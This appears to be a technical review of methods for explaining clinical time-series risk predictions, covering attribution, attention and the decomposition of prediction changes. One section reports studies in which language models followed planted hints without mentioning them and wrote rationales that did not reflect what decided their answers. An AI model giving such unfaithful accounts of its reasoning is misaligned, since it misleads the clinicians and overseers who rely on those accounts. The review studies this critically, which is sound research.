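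Two related papers apply the same idea to sepsis. *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction* introduces Positional Explanation, which splits a measurement's attribution into one part for its content and another for its position. It applies this method to versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and Mamba, a newer type of sequence model, that were further trained to predict sepsis. *Interpreting Sepsis Prediction through Positional Explanation* presents PaX, which gives each measurement a "what" score and a "when" score, and adds the medical language model MedGemma to the comparison. It also reports signs that may give early warning of deterioration. A "when" score shows that a model responds to a measurement's timing, but only a study of patients could establish whether acting at that time would help them.

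### Replacing a measurement with a plausible one

FIT, which Tonekaboni and colleagues published in 2020, uses a more direct method, comparing the model's output with and without a new observation. It replaces the missing observation with values from a generative model, a second model trained to produce realistic measurements from the rest of the patient's record. This reduces the risk of out-of-distribution inputs.

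According to Kim and colleagues, FIT compares the outputs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the risk is p with the observation and q without it, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If a new lactate result raises the risk from 10% to 40%, the divergence is 0.31, and if another result lowers it from 40% to 10%, the divergence is 0.23. Both numbers are positive, so a clinician cannot tell from the score whether the risk rose or fell.

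FIT focuses on the moment a measurement arrives, but some measurements take effect later. A lactate result at 02:00 might barely change the prediction then, but greatly increase the model's response to a drop in blood pressure at 05:00. WinIT, by Leung and colleagues, extends FIT by adding up a measurement's effects on predictions over several later steps. It still reports only the size of the effect. Both methods also require training the generative model and then running it for every explanation. Kim and colleagues consider this too slow for urgent clinical use, though they were promoting their own faster method, DeltaSHAP, which mainly explains the change between two predictions.

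### Learning which cells to hide

Dynamask (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) looks for the parts of a record that can be hidden with little change to the model's prediction. It gives each cell a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the patient's value, a weight of 0 replaces it with an average of the same measurement at nearby times, and a weight in between mixes the two. It then adjusts all 1,440 weights over many rounds to hide as much as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original. The cells still visible at the end form the explanation.

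The weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a measurement raises or lowers the predicted risk. The mask can mark a high lactate that raises the risk and a normal blood pressure that lowers it in the same way. It also has to be fitted again for each prediction, which makes the method slow for a monitoring model.

Replacing a reading with the average of nearby ones suits measurements that change from hour to hour, but it works badly after forward-filling. When the same lactate value fills 12 cells in a row, replacing a cell in the middle with the average of its neighbours changes nothing. The mask could therefore mark lactate as unimportant even if the model relied on it heavily.

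Extrmask, a later method in this family, learns the replacement values as well as the mask. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) found that newer mask methods of this kind tended to give no importance to readings that lowered a prediction.

### Integrated gradients with part of the record held fixed

Integrated gradients needs no modification to give every cell a signed number, since each cell is an input. It also takes little compute, because one backward pass through a neural network gives the gradients for all 1,440 cells. The number of passes depends on the number of steps along the path from the baseline to the patient's values, not on the size of the table.

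The path causes problems with time series. The usual baseline is zero, which represents the average patient if the developers have standardized the data. Halfway along the path, every reading is half as far from average as it was in the original record. A rising or falling lactate keeps its direction, so the calculation never shows what would happen if the pattern over time were disrupted. Jang and colleagues add that a record shrunk in this way may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

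Their method, TIMING, shrinks only part of the record towards zero and leaves other stretches of time at the patient's real values. It repeats this with many random selections:

$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d}(x)=x_{t,d}\;\mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(\alpha(M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha\;\middle|\;M_{t,d}=1\right]$$

Here x<sub>t,d</sub> is the reading of feature d at time t. The mask M is 1 for cells that shrink and 0 for cells that stay fixed, and ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. The average covers only selections in which the cell being explained shrinks. Computing the whole integral for each selection would take a lot of computation, so the program draws a new selection at each step along a single path. On MIMIC-III records, with a small recurrent network, this took about 0.04 seconds per patient.

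With this change, TIMING no longer satisfies completeness, so its numbers need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. A display should therefore not sum them and present the result as "lactate's share of the risk". In some patients whose deaths the model had predicted correctly, TIMING ranked lactate highest, which Jang and colleagues describe as consistent with medical knowledge. This agreement makes the explanations plausible but does not show that they are faithful to the model.

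### Matching the method to the data

| Method | Output | Sign | Substitute for a hidden value | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSHAP | Scores for features, times or cells, with early history merged | Yes | Reference values | Sampled subsets, fewer after merging |
| WindowSHAP | A score for each feature and window | Yes | Reference values | Subsets of windows |
| TempShap | A score for each cell | Yes, for accuracy instead of risk | Training average | One run per cell for each order |
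| OrdShap | A value score and a position score for each event | Yes, for both | Mask or reference values | Subsets multiplied by orders |
| FIT and WinIT | A score for each feature and time | No | Values from a generative model | Training and running a second model |
| Dynamask | A weight for each cell | No | Average of nearby readings | Fitting a mask for each prediction |
| TIMING | A score for each cell | Yes | Zero, with some stretches kept real | One gradient pass per step |

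With sparse records, such as daily blood tests or clinic visits, the first task is to avoid treating forward-filled copies of a result as separate tests. Grouping does this if the windows follow the actual tests, so that a result and all the cells filled from it count as one player. If the model reads a list of events instead of an hourly table, OrdShap fits well because each event appears only once. Dynamask is a poor choice here, for the reason given above.

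When vital signs are recorded densely, the attribution of a single measurement is of little use to a clinician. A pulse recorded every minute for 48 hours, for example, gives 2,880 values. Attributing the prediction to windows of about an hour makes the explanation easier to read. TIMING is a good alternative for neural networks because it keeps stretches of the data intact, which preserves some of the pattern over time. It needs gradients, so it cannot explain a model made of decision trees.

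For real-time use, the time allowed matters more than a method's reputation for speed. At 0.04 seconds each, TIMING could explain an hourly prediction for a ward of 20 patients in less than a second, and a hospital could tolerate a method that took minutes. Continuous monitoring allows less time. *ShaTS* (2025) tested Shapley explanations for faults in industrial equipment, with a limit of one second. Calculating a value for every cell and adding them up afterwards soon exceeded the limit as the input window grew. Treating each of the 44 sensors and actuators as a single player from the start kept the time nearly constant. In a hospital, the same grouping would quickly show which feature mattered but not when, so patients A and B would both get the explanation "lactate, +20" again. Splitting each feature into two windows, the last few hours and everything before, would be enough to tell them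 apart.

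## Explanations that the model produces itself

The methods covered so far examine a finished model from outside. Some developers instead build a model whose internal weights serve as the explanation, or have a language model write out its reasons as it predicts. Neither kind of explanation is guaranteed to be faithful, because a weight can be used in the calculation without showing what the output depends on, and a language model can give reasons that had no effect on its answer.

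### RETAIN's two sets of weights

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) presents a neural network for sequences of clinic visits, where each visit is a set of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The network uses attention, which calculates how much weight each part of the input gets. One recurrent network reads the visits from latest to earliest and gives each visit j a positive weight α<sub>j</sub>, with the weights adding up to 1. A second recurrent network gives each visit a list of weights β<sub>j</sub>, each between −1 and 1, which scale the numbers that represent the visit's codes.

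Everything after the weights is simple addition and multiplication, so the output splits exactly into one piece for each code in each visit:

$$\omega_{j,k}=\alpha_j\,W(\beta_j\odot e_k)\,x_{j,k}$$

Here e<sub>k</sub> is the list of numbers that represents code k, W holds the output weights, and x<sub>j,k</sub> is 1 if code k appears in visit j and 0 if it doesn't. The contribution ω is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of the event to the chance of no event. It can be positive or negative, whereas α is always positive and covers all the codes of a visit together. The visit weights alone therefore show which visits mattered, but not which codes mattered or whether they raised or lowered the predicted chance of the event.

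With invented numbers, a patient with two visits might look like this:

| Visit | Code | Visit weight α | Rest of the formula | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Skin lesion | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.02 |
| June | Irregular heartbeat | 0.8 | +1.5 | +1.20 |
| June | Heart valve disease | 0.8 | +1.0 | +0.80 |

The contributions total 2.02. If the model's constant is −3, the log-odds are −0.98, which is a risk of about 27%. The contributions and the constant account for the whole prediction, but the formula holds α and β fixed. The model calculates both from the whole record, so removing a code can change them. Without the code for irregular heartbeat, June's weight might fall to 0.5 and January's rise to 0.5. The log-odds would then drop by 1.47, not by the 1.20 in the table.

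Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on records from Sutter Health, a Californian health system, using 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. Given a patient from each group, it ranked the one with heart failure higher 87% of the time. An ordinary recurrent network did equally well, and logistic regression scored 79%. In one patient's record, recent heart problems contributed most to the prediction and old skin problems contributed little. Reversing the order of the visits cut the predicted risk from 25% to 9%, so the model uses the order. Adding two drugs for irregular heartbeat to the original record lowered the predicted risk from 25% to 22%. Choi and colleagues took this as a sign that the right drugs can reduce a patient's risk, but it only shows that the model's output falls when the codes for those drugs appear.

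A later model, *Chain-of-Influence* (2025), also tracks indirect effects. It builds a graph of how each feature at each time influences the others, so low blood pressure could contribute to a prediction both directly and through a later change in kidney function. The paper uses deletion tests to check the explanations.

### Are attention weights explanations?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested this on several text tasks, including two that used hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, recognising diabetes and telling acute from chronic anaemia. On these two tasks, the correlation between ranking words by attention and ranking them by gradients was between 0.38 and 0.47, where 1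 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Jain and Wallace also often found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. For one film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" still gave a strongly negative prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the second test. A network learns to calculate its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, does not show that any trained model would have produced the replacements. They also argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so an alternative explanation does not refute it.

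Their own experiments partly support their argument. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. It made almost no difference on two news tasks, so attention could explain little about the predictions there. They then trained alternative models to reach similar predictions with different attention weights, and passed each set of weights to a simpler model that processed every word in isolation. On the diabetes task, the original weights gave an F1 score of 0.753 and the alternative weights 0.503. On the anaemia task, the scores were 0.931 and 0.932, so the test did not distinguish between the two sets of weights.

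Much of the dispute is about whether an explanation has to be the only one possible. A developer who wants to know what one trained model weighted heavily can accept several explanations. But a doctor who uses an attention map to conclude that a particular visit is why the risk is high has a problem if another map highlights a different visit and fits the same risk.

Jain and Wallace's objection probably applies less to RETAIN than to the networks they tested. Those networks mix each word with its neighbours before applying attention, so a weight on "waste" is partly a weight on the words around it. With a simpler network that kept the words separate, the correlations rose to 0.68 on diabetes and 0.81 on anaemia. RETAIN also keeps each visit's codes separate until it applies the weights. But neither team tested RETAIN, and its weights still depend on the whole record.

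Other clinical results give little support to raw attention weights. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) covered five tasks on two sets of records and found that attention made predictions much more accurate but that treating its weights as explanations was unwarranted. In ratings collected by Hardt and colleagues, attention scored 33%, closer to random choice (24%) than to their best method (57%), though those ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. In *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, Yang and Liu (2026) call the reliability of attention weights debated but recommend models like RETAIN, with clear attention maps, for cancer treatment histories. A hospital that follows this advice should at least display the signed contributions instead of the visit weights.

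### Concepts with a time attached

Clinicians often think in broader terms than single readings, such as "the kidneys are getting worse". *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (2020) looked for such a concept inside a trained network. The researchers used 161 hospital stays to find the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from other patients. They then measured how closely a patient's record matched that direction over time. In one example, the match began to rise along with the predicted risk. The paper acknowledges that this is expected, because the concept was defined by the same event that the model predicts.

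*Temporal Concept Tracing* (Badhon, Bozdag and colleagues, 2025) builds concepts into a model that predicts acute kidney injury in intensive care. The model learns the concepts without labels from clinicians, using convolutional filters that slide along the record and respond to short patterns. For example, a filter with weights of −1, 0 and +1 subtracts the first of three readings from the last. If creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, goes from 0.9 to 1.0 to 1.3 mg/dL, the filter gives 0.4, while a flat series gives 0. The model predicts risk from patterns like these, and a gradient calculation then shows which concept mattered to the prediction and when.

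MedAlpaca, a language model adapted for medicine, then turns the result into text for the bedside. Badhon and colleagues compared their tracing with occlusion, which blanks out parts of the input, and LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions for inputs similar to one patient's, on MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the Boston records. They report that tracing was faster and scored better on comprehensiveness (how much the prediction changes without the highlighted inputs) and sufficiency (how well those inputs alone reproduce the prediction). They also report that it located turning points in patients' records better than concept models built with ordinary dense layers or attention.

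Those measures test the traced inputs, not the quality of the text. Suppose the tracing finds that a rise in creatinine between 02:00 and 06:00 increased the risk, and the text reads: "Creatinine has risen since 02:00, probably because of gentamicin. Consider stopping the drug." The cause and the advice did not come from the attribution. MedAlpaca could have added both from general medical knowledge. They might be right, but a reader would take them for part of the prediction model's reasoning. Even the name of a concept can be an addition, because patterns that the model learns without labels don't come with names. A safer display would mark which statements come from the tracing and which from the language model.

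*TRIAGE* (2026) shows why better-sounding text can mislead. Its system uses a language model to reason about intensive-care measurements and predict risk. The researchers compared the system's rationales with text that GPT-5.1 wrote from another model's attributions. For one survivor, TRIAGE treated full consciousness as a good sign and low bicarbonate as a bad one, and it noted that urine output had risen from 5–30 to 300–400 mL per hour. The attributions treated full consciousness as bad and low bicarbonate as good, and picked out only isolated late measurements. TRIAGE's account makes more medical sense, and two clinicians reviewed the interpretations. But the attributions could accurately describe a model that had learned odd associations, and TRIAGE's sensible rationale does not show that its prediction depended on the trend in urine output.

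### Scoring what a rationale says about time

An explanation such as "creatinine has climbed steadily since gentamicin was started on Monday" gives a direction, a starting date and an order of events, and it suggests a cause. A rater can check all but the cause against the record. Any of these claims can be wrong even if the final prediction is right.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model*, responses, published in September, set out a scheme for rating such text. It has seven domains, each with scores from 1 to 5, and one of them covers time:

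| What the rater checks | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time boundaries | Uses information from outside the relevant period | Keeps to the period and refers to dates or times in the record |
| Trends | Misses an important trend or gets its direction wrong | Gives the direction and, where possible, the size and clinical meaning |
| Order of events | Puts events out of sequence | Puts them in order, with clear times |
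| Trajectory | Missing or wrong about whether the patient is improving, stable or deteriorating | Correct, graded and linked to management |

The first three checks draw on TIMER-Bench, an existing test. The paper adds the link to management and says that it needs separate validation. A further scale, in another domain, rates how well a model revises its view when new evidence arrives. Raters use it only for cases where such a revision is visible.

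The temporal score is the average of the checks that apply, which can hide a serious mistake. A rationale with perfect dates, trends and sequence that wrongly calls a deteriorating patient stable would score 5, 5, 5 and 1, an average of 4. The rubric's separate flag for safety-critical errors might catch the mistake if the people who prepared the case had listed it as safety-critical. Nobody has tested whether raters agree when they use the rubric, or whether its scores are useful in practice.

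Jiang and colleagues also say that their scores apply to the text, not to the process that produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of such schemes, makes the same distinction, noting that a rationale can be complete and correct without having caused the answer. Testing whether the rationale caused the answer requires an experiment on the model.

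### Do medical rationales reflect what decided the answer?

In *Faithful or Just Plausible*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to answer 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and write out their reasoning. The researchers then blanked out one reasoning step at a time and asked again. Blanking out a step changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

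They also report that blanking a step corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. This second result is weak because the correction rate covers only questions that a model first got wrong (8 out of 100 for ChatGPT), and accuracy over all 100 questions fell slightly for every model. The 10% figure is also open to interpretation, because a model that relies on several overlapping clues can lose any one of them without changing its answer.

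A second experiment gives clearer evidence because the researchers controlled what influenced the answer. They added a hint to the question, a line naming one option as correct. When the hint was wrong, the models chose that option 74–85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. Patient records contain similar hints, such as an earlier doctor's note that says "probable urinary infection". A model could adopt that diagnosis and then justify it using only laboratory results.

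Afolabi and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that support the same conclusion. Ji and colleagues tested medical models with seven kinds of hint on the MedOmni-45° benchmark, and no model both performed strongly and handled the hints safely. Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers". Every model's accuracy fell substantially, which suggests that the models had partly relied on familiar patterns.

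*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six mostly smaller models on 150 exam questions. Each model answered and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. In one question about a newborn, a model cited both facial abnormalities and a heart defect, but only removing the heart defect changed its answer.

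Removing a cited concept changed correct answers less often (21%) than incorrect ones (40%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. A simpler possibility is that an unsure model changes its answer after almost any alteration, and models are more often unsure about questions they get wrong. Bolla and colleagues also reworded the questions without removing any facts. This changed the answers of OpenBioLLM, the least accurate model, 51% of the time, whereas removing a cited concept changed them only 28% of the time. For MiniMax the figures were 14% and 13%. Rewording a whole question is a bigger alteration than removing one phrase, so the comparison is rough, but some of the 23.3% is probably due to chance. The difference was clearer for MedGemma, the most accurate model, which changed its answers 10% of the time after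 rewording and 23% after removal.

Agreement between models also did not mean that their explanations were similar. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 9%. A hospital that consulted two models could therefore get the same diagnosis with almost entirely different justifications.

These experiments used multiple-choice exam questions about a single moment. The review of rubrics found no equivalent test for free text about a patient's record over time, so the evidence for monitoring is indirect.

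### A rationale after a new creatinine result

An invented case shows what such a test could look like. A woman has abdominal surgery on Monday. Her creatinine is 0.9 mg/dL at 08:00 that day and 1.1 at 08:00 on Tuesday. At 05:00 on Wednesday, a language model processes her record and outputs "no" when asked whether she has acute kidney injury. A creatinine result of 1.3 arrives at 06:00, nothing else changes, and the output becomes "yes".

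This answer is correct under the definition in *ViSTA* (2026), a study of language models that read clinical measurements over time. The definition requires creatinine to rise by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times an earlier value within seven days. Her creatinine has risen by 0.4 mg/dL in 46 hours.

Here are two rationales the model might write:

- **A:** "Creatinine has risen from 0.9 to 1.3 since Monday morning. This is more than 0.3 within 48 hours, which meets the definition of acute kidney injury."
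- **B:** "She had low blood pressure during surgery on Monday, then received gentamicin, and has passed little urine since Tuesday night. Her kidney function is getting worse."

B is accurate and sounds thoughtful, but every event in it was already in the record at 05:00, when the answer was "no". It retells the history and leaves out the result that arrived in between. Running the model again on altered records would show what changed the answer. Each version needs several runs because the answers can vary by chance. Suppose they come out like this:

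| Record given to the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| Everything up to 05:00 | No |
| The same record plus a creatinine of 1.3 | Yes |
| The same record plus a creatinine of 1.1 | No |
| Creatinine of 1.3, without the low blood pressure, gentamicin and low urine output | Yes |
| Creatinine of 1.3, with Monday's value changed from 0.9 to 1.2 | Yes |

The first three rows show that the answer changed because of the value of 1.3, not merely because a new test had appeared. The fourth shows that none of the events in B was needed, so only A identifies the right result.

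The last row shows a problem with A too. With Monday's creatinine at 1.2, the largest rise is 0.2 and the patient no longer meets the definition, but the model still answers "yes". The model may answer "yes" to any creatinine above about 1.2, in which case the 48-hour rule in A did not affect the answer. A rater using the rubric's temporal domain might give A an average of 4.5, taking two points off trajectory because A leaves out management. The same rater might give B a 4. These reruns would not change either score, because the rater sees only the text.

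## Splitting a rise or fall in risk into its parts

In the creatinine case, only one new result came between the two answers, but a monitoring model's input changes much more from one prediction to the next. When a 48-hour window moves forward by an hour, it gains a new hour of readings and loses the oldest, and the remaining 47 hours of readings become an hour older. Each of these changes can affect the predicted risk, so a list of new readings may not explain why it rose or fell.

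### The change between two windows

*Delta-XAI*, which Kim and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives a formal definition of the prediction change. A model f reads the last W steps of the record. For an earlier time T<sub>1</sub> and a later time T<sub>2</sub>, the prediction change is

$$\Delta=f(X_{T_2-W+1:T_2})-f(X_{T_1-W+1:T_1})$$

where the subscripts give the first and last step in each window. If the model chooses between several outcomes, someone has to decide which outcome's probability to follow. Kim and colleagues normally follow the one that rose most. For a model that predicts sepsis or no sepsis, a fall in the sepsis risk then counts as a rise in the probability of no sepsis, and a reading that helped to lower the risk gets a positive number. A ward display would be easier to read if it always followed the sepsis risk, so that a plus sign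 always meant a higher risk.

The definition also requires the two times to be less than W steps apart, so that their windows overlap. With a 48-hour window, a doctor could compare the current risk with the risk at this morning's ward round, but not with the risk at admission three days ago.

### Four hours of lactate

Suppose a model predicts risk using only a patient's last three hourly readings of lactate excess, the amount by which lactate exceeds its normal level. It starts from a risk of 10%. For each unit of excess, it adds 10 percentage points for the newest reading, 5 for the middle one and 2 for the oldest. The patient's excess at hours 1 to 4 is 3, 1, 1 and 0.

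| Reading | Lactate excess | Points at hour 3 | Points at hour 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 3 | +6 | Outside the window | −6 |
| Hour 2 | 1 | +5 | +2 | −3 |
| Hour 3 | 1 | +10 | +5 | −5 |
| Hour 4 | 0 | Not yet taken | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Predicted risk | | 31% | 17% | −14 |

The risk has fallen by 14 points, 6 because the hour 1 reading dropped out and 8 because the readings from hours 2 and 3 aged. The new reading contributes nothing because its excess is zero, which is the table's baseline. A snapshot at hour 4 would list contributions of +2, +5 and 0, so a doctor would see only reasons for a higher risk even though the patient's risk had almost halved.

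The 6 points also depend on the window length the developers chose. With a four-hour window, the high reading from hour 1 might still be raising the risk.

### The decomposition theorem

Kim and colleagues prove that the same split works for any model and any number of features, provided that the attribution method is linear and complete and uses a fixed baseline. A linear method, applied to the difference between two models, gives the difference between their separate attributions. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both linear in this sense. If φ<sub>t,d</sub>(T) is the attribution of feature d at step t in the snapshot at time T, then

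$$\Delta=\underbrace{\sum_{t=T_1+1}^{T_2}\sum_d\phi_{t,d}(T_2)}_{\text{new readings}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=T_2-W+1}^{T_1}\sum_d\big[\phi_{t,d}(T_2)-\phi_{t,d}(T_1)\big]}_{\text{readings in both windows}}-\underbrace{\sum_{t=T_1-W+1}^{T_2-W}\sum_d\phi_{t,d}(T_1)}_{\text{departed readings}}$$

The change in the prediction is what the new readings add, plus the change in the effect of readings that appear in both windows, minus what the readings that dropped out used to add. For the lactate patient, this is 0 − 8 − 6.

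By completeness, the attributions at T<sub>2</sub> add up to the later prediction minus the baseline prediction, and those at T<sub>1</sub> add up to the earlier prediction minus the same baseline prediction. Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the baseline prediction and leaves Δ. Sorting the attributions by the window they belong to completes the proof.

In the lactate model, the middle term changes only through ageing. In a more complicated model, a new reading can also change the effect of an old one. A drop in blood pressure at 05:00 might make the 02:00 lactate result count for more, and the theorem would place that increase in the middle term even though the blood pressure caused it.

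The three parts can also be large when the readings and the risk stay the same. If the lactate excess were 1 at all four hours, the risk would be 27% at both hour 3 and hour 4. The new reading would add 10 points, ageing would remove 8 and the departed reading would remove 2. A display of the three parts would therefore show +10 for the new lactate reading in a stable patient. Adding up the changes for each feature gives zero for lactate, which is a better summary for the bedside, although it doesn't show which readings were involved.

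Forward-filling causes a similar problem. Suppose nobody takes a sample at hour 4 and the software copies the excess of 1 from hour 3. The copied value then gets +10 as a "new reading", even though the risk falls by 4 points. Kim and colleagues present a made-up case in which an explanation of the change gives little weight to copied values. The theorem does not guarantee this result, which depends on the baseline. SWING, their method for explaining prediction changes, uses the patient's own earlier windows as the baseline.

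### When subtracting two explanations works

The theorem justifies subtracting one snapshot explanation from another. *Why did the prediction change?* (Wang, 2024), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a tool that does this for engineers who monitor wind turbines. An engineer picks two dates, and the tool lists each feature's value on both dates and how much its contribution changed, with the largest changes first. In one example, the predicted chance of brake-pad failure was 5.5 percentage points lower on 30 January 2020 than on 10 January. The three features with the largest changes had each switched from raising the prediction to lowering it, or the reverse.

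Splitting the change in risk into its parts is more useful than printing the two explanations side by side, which leaves the reader to find the differences. *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (2024), which explains, among other things, why one house costs more than another, points out that two explanations side by side are not a comparison.

Subtraction gives misleading results with many other methods. Suppose a reading lowers the risk by 10 points in the first prediction and raises it by 10 in the second, so its effect changes by 20 points. A method that reports only the size of an effect scores the reading 10 both times, and subtraction gives zero. Attention weights such as RETAIN's visit weights add up to 1 at every prediction, so their differences always add up to zero, however much the risk has changed.

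Even with a complete method, the differences between two sets of attributions don't add up to the change in risk if the baseline changes. Suppose the software compares each patient with the average patient on the same day of their stay, and the average risk is 8% on day one and 12% on day two. A patient's risk rises from 20% to 30%. The first set of attributions adds up to 12 percentage points and the second to 18, so the differences add up to 6 points instead of 10.

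Explaining only the differences between the readings is also not enough, because a model may respond very differently to a temperature rise from 36.5°C to 37.5°C than to one from 38.5°C to 39.5°C, even though both are rises of 1°C.

Kim and colleagues tested subtraction with Dynamask, whose scores are unsigned and not complete, on a MIMIC-III model that predicts death within 24 hours. They removed the 50 cells that each explanation ranked highest, one at a time, and added up how far the calculated prediction change moved. Subtracting two Dynamask explanations scored 0.14, while applying Dynamask directly to the change scored 11.72. The comparison covers only Dynamask, for which subtraction had no justification, so it is not evidence against subtracting two sets of Shapley values.

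Separate explanations can also vary widely over a short time. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied 14 methods to a model that updates its prediction of circulatory failure every five minutes. For two patients already in circulatory failure, they compared the attributions for two predictions five minutes apart. Attributions from gradient, SHAP and ablation methods changed sharply between the two predictions, although the patients' condition was unlikely to have changed much. Yadav and Subbian also saw no clear way to combine the separate attributions, either by averaging them or by merging them over a moving window.

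Two patients are too few to show how common this is, and the methods may not be the only cause. The gradient and SHAP methods assigned most of the importance to the current time step, which is a different step five minutes later. In the lactate example, the contribution of the hour 3 reading halves within an hour because of how the model weighs older readings. Yadav and Subbian prefer learned masks such as Dynamask, which can be constrained to vary smoothly over time. A smoother map is easier to read, but its weights still don't show whether an input raised or lowered the risk.

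### Explaining the difference directly

The alternative is to treat the prediction change as the output of a new model. Kim and colleagues write a small function g, which they call a wrapper, around the original model:

$$g(X_{T_1-W+1:T_2})=f(X_{T_2-W+1:T_2})-f(X_{T_1-W+1:T_1})$$

The function g takes all the data from the start of the earlier window to the end of the later one, runs the original model on each window, and returns the difference between the two predictions. Using g doesn't require retraining the model, and an ordinary explanation method can explain g as it would explain a single prediction.

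For the lactate patient, g takes the readings from all four hours and returns −14. A method that removes one reading at a time might set the excess at hour 3 to zero, which it must do in both windows at once. This lowers the earlier risk from 31% to 21% and the later risk from 17% to 12%, so g becomes −9. The hour 3 reading therefore accounts for −5 of the change, as in the table.

Kim and colleagues applied 14 existing methods to g, and four of them needed changes. FIT, for example, compares probabilities, and g is not a probability because it can be negative. GradSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, lost completeness because the two windows could have different baselines. They fixed this by running GradSHAP on each window separately with a shared baseline and subtracting the results.

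For a linear and complete method with a fixed baseline, the wrapper and subtraction give the same answer, but subtraction usually takes less work. A hospital that stores 24 hourly snapshot explanations can compare any of the 276 possible pairs by subtraction without running the explanation method again, whereas the wrapper needs a new calculation for each pair.

The wrapper also does not fix a method's own weaknesses. When Kim and colleagues applied Dynamask to g, the correlation between Dynamask's weights and the measured effects of removing cells was only 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match.

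### Credit for things that did not change

Even a valid subtraction can give credit to a measurement that has stayed the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a model that multiplies two inputs, both now equal to 1. With a baseline of 0 for both, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each input half the credit. If only the first input's baseline is changed to 1, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the second.

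In a clinical version, the first input could be fast breathing and the second high lactate, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. At the ward round, the patient was breathing fast but had normal lactate, so the output was 0. Now lactate is high too, and the output is 1.

| Calculation | Fast breathing | High lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot at the ward round, zero baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Snapshot now, zero baseline | ½ | ½ |
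| Difference between the snapshots | ½ | ½ |
| Attribution now, with the ward-round values as baseline | 0 | 1 |

Only lactate has changed, but subtraction attributes half of the increase in risk to breathing, as does the wrapper with a zero baseline. This split is valid because fast breathing matters more to this model now that lactate is high. But a doctor asking what has changed in the patient would want the last row.

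The baseline has to match the doctor's question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) says that ordinary Shapley values explain why the model gave this prediction instead of its average prediction, and that there may be no real case with that average. *The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends choosing the comparison to suit the question. For example, an explanation of why software gave an essay a B+ should compare it with essays that got an A−, not with all essays. For an alert about a rising risk, the patient's own earlier values are the obvious choice.

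### Hardt and colleagues' four approaches

In 2019, Hardt and colleagues introduced the problem of explaining a rise in predicted risk. They compared four ways of adapting existing explanations to clinical alerts, and their most successful method used the patient's earlier values as the baseline.

The simplest method is time restriction, which computes an ordinary snapshot explanation and keeps only the results that arrived between the two times. For the lactate patient, this would leave only the hour 4 reading, which has an attribution of zero, so it would explain none of the 14-point fall. Time restriction also keeps a new heart rate reading even when the heart rate has been high for two days.

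Time-differencing subtracts the score of earlier results from the score of a new result on the same test. Hardt and colleagues applied it to two statistics that do not depend on a prediction model. The odds ratio compares the odds of death for results in a given range with the odds for results outside it, and the Rothman index divides the risk for results in a range by the risk for an average result. If a heart rate of 120 has an odds ratio of 3 and yesterday's heart rate was in the same range, the difference is zero. The formula subtracts the highest earlier score, which can hide a relapse. If lactate was 6 at admission, fell to 1.2 and has now risen to 4, the new result still scores lower than the one at admission. Hardt and colleagues mention subtracting the most recent score as an alternative.

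The third approach credits each new result with the change in risk that occurred when it arrived. The network reads one result at a time, so these changes add up exactly to the total change, and later results never alter the scores of earlier ones. The weakness is that when results have a joint effect, each result's share depends on the order in which they arrived. In the earlier example with breathing rate and lactate, lactate would get 20 points if it arrived second and 4 if it arrived first.

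To reduce the noise in these small steps, Hardt and colleagues trained the network with a penalty on the square of each change in predicted risk. A jump of 0.3 in one step adds 0.09 to the penalty, while three steps of 0.1 add 0.03 in total, so the network learns to change its prediction gradually. The penalty may also delay part of the network's response to an important result until after the next, unrelated result arrives.

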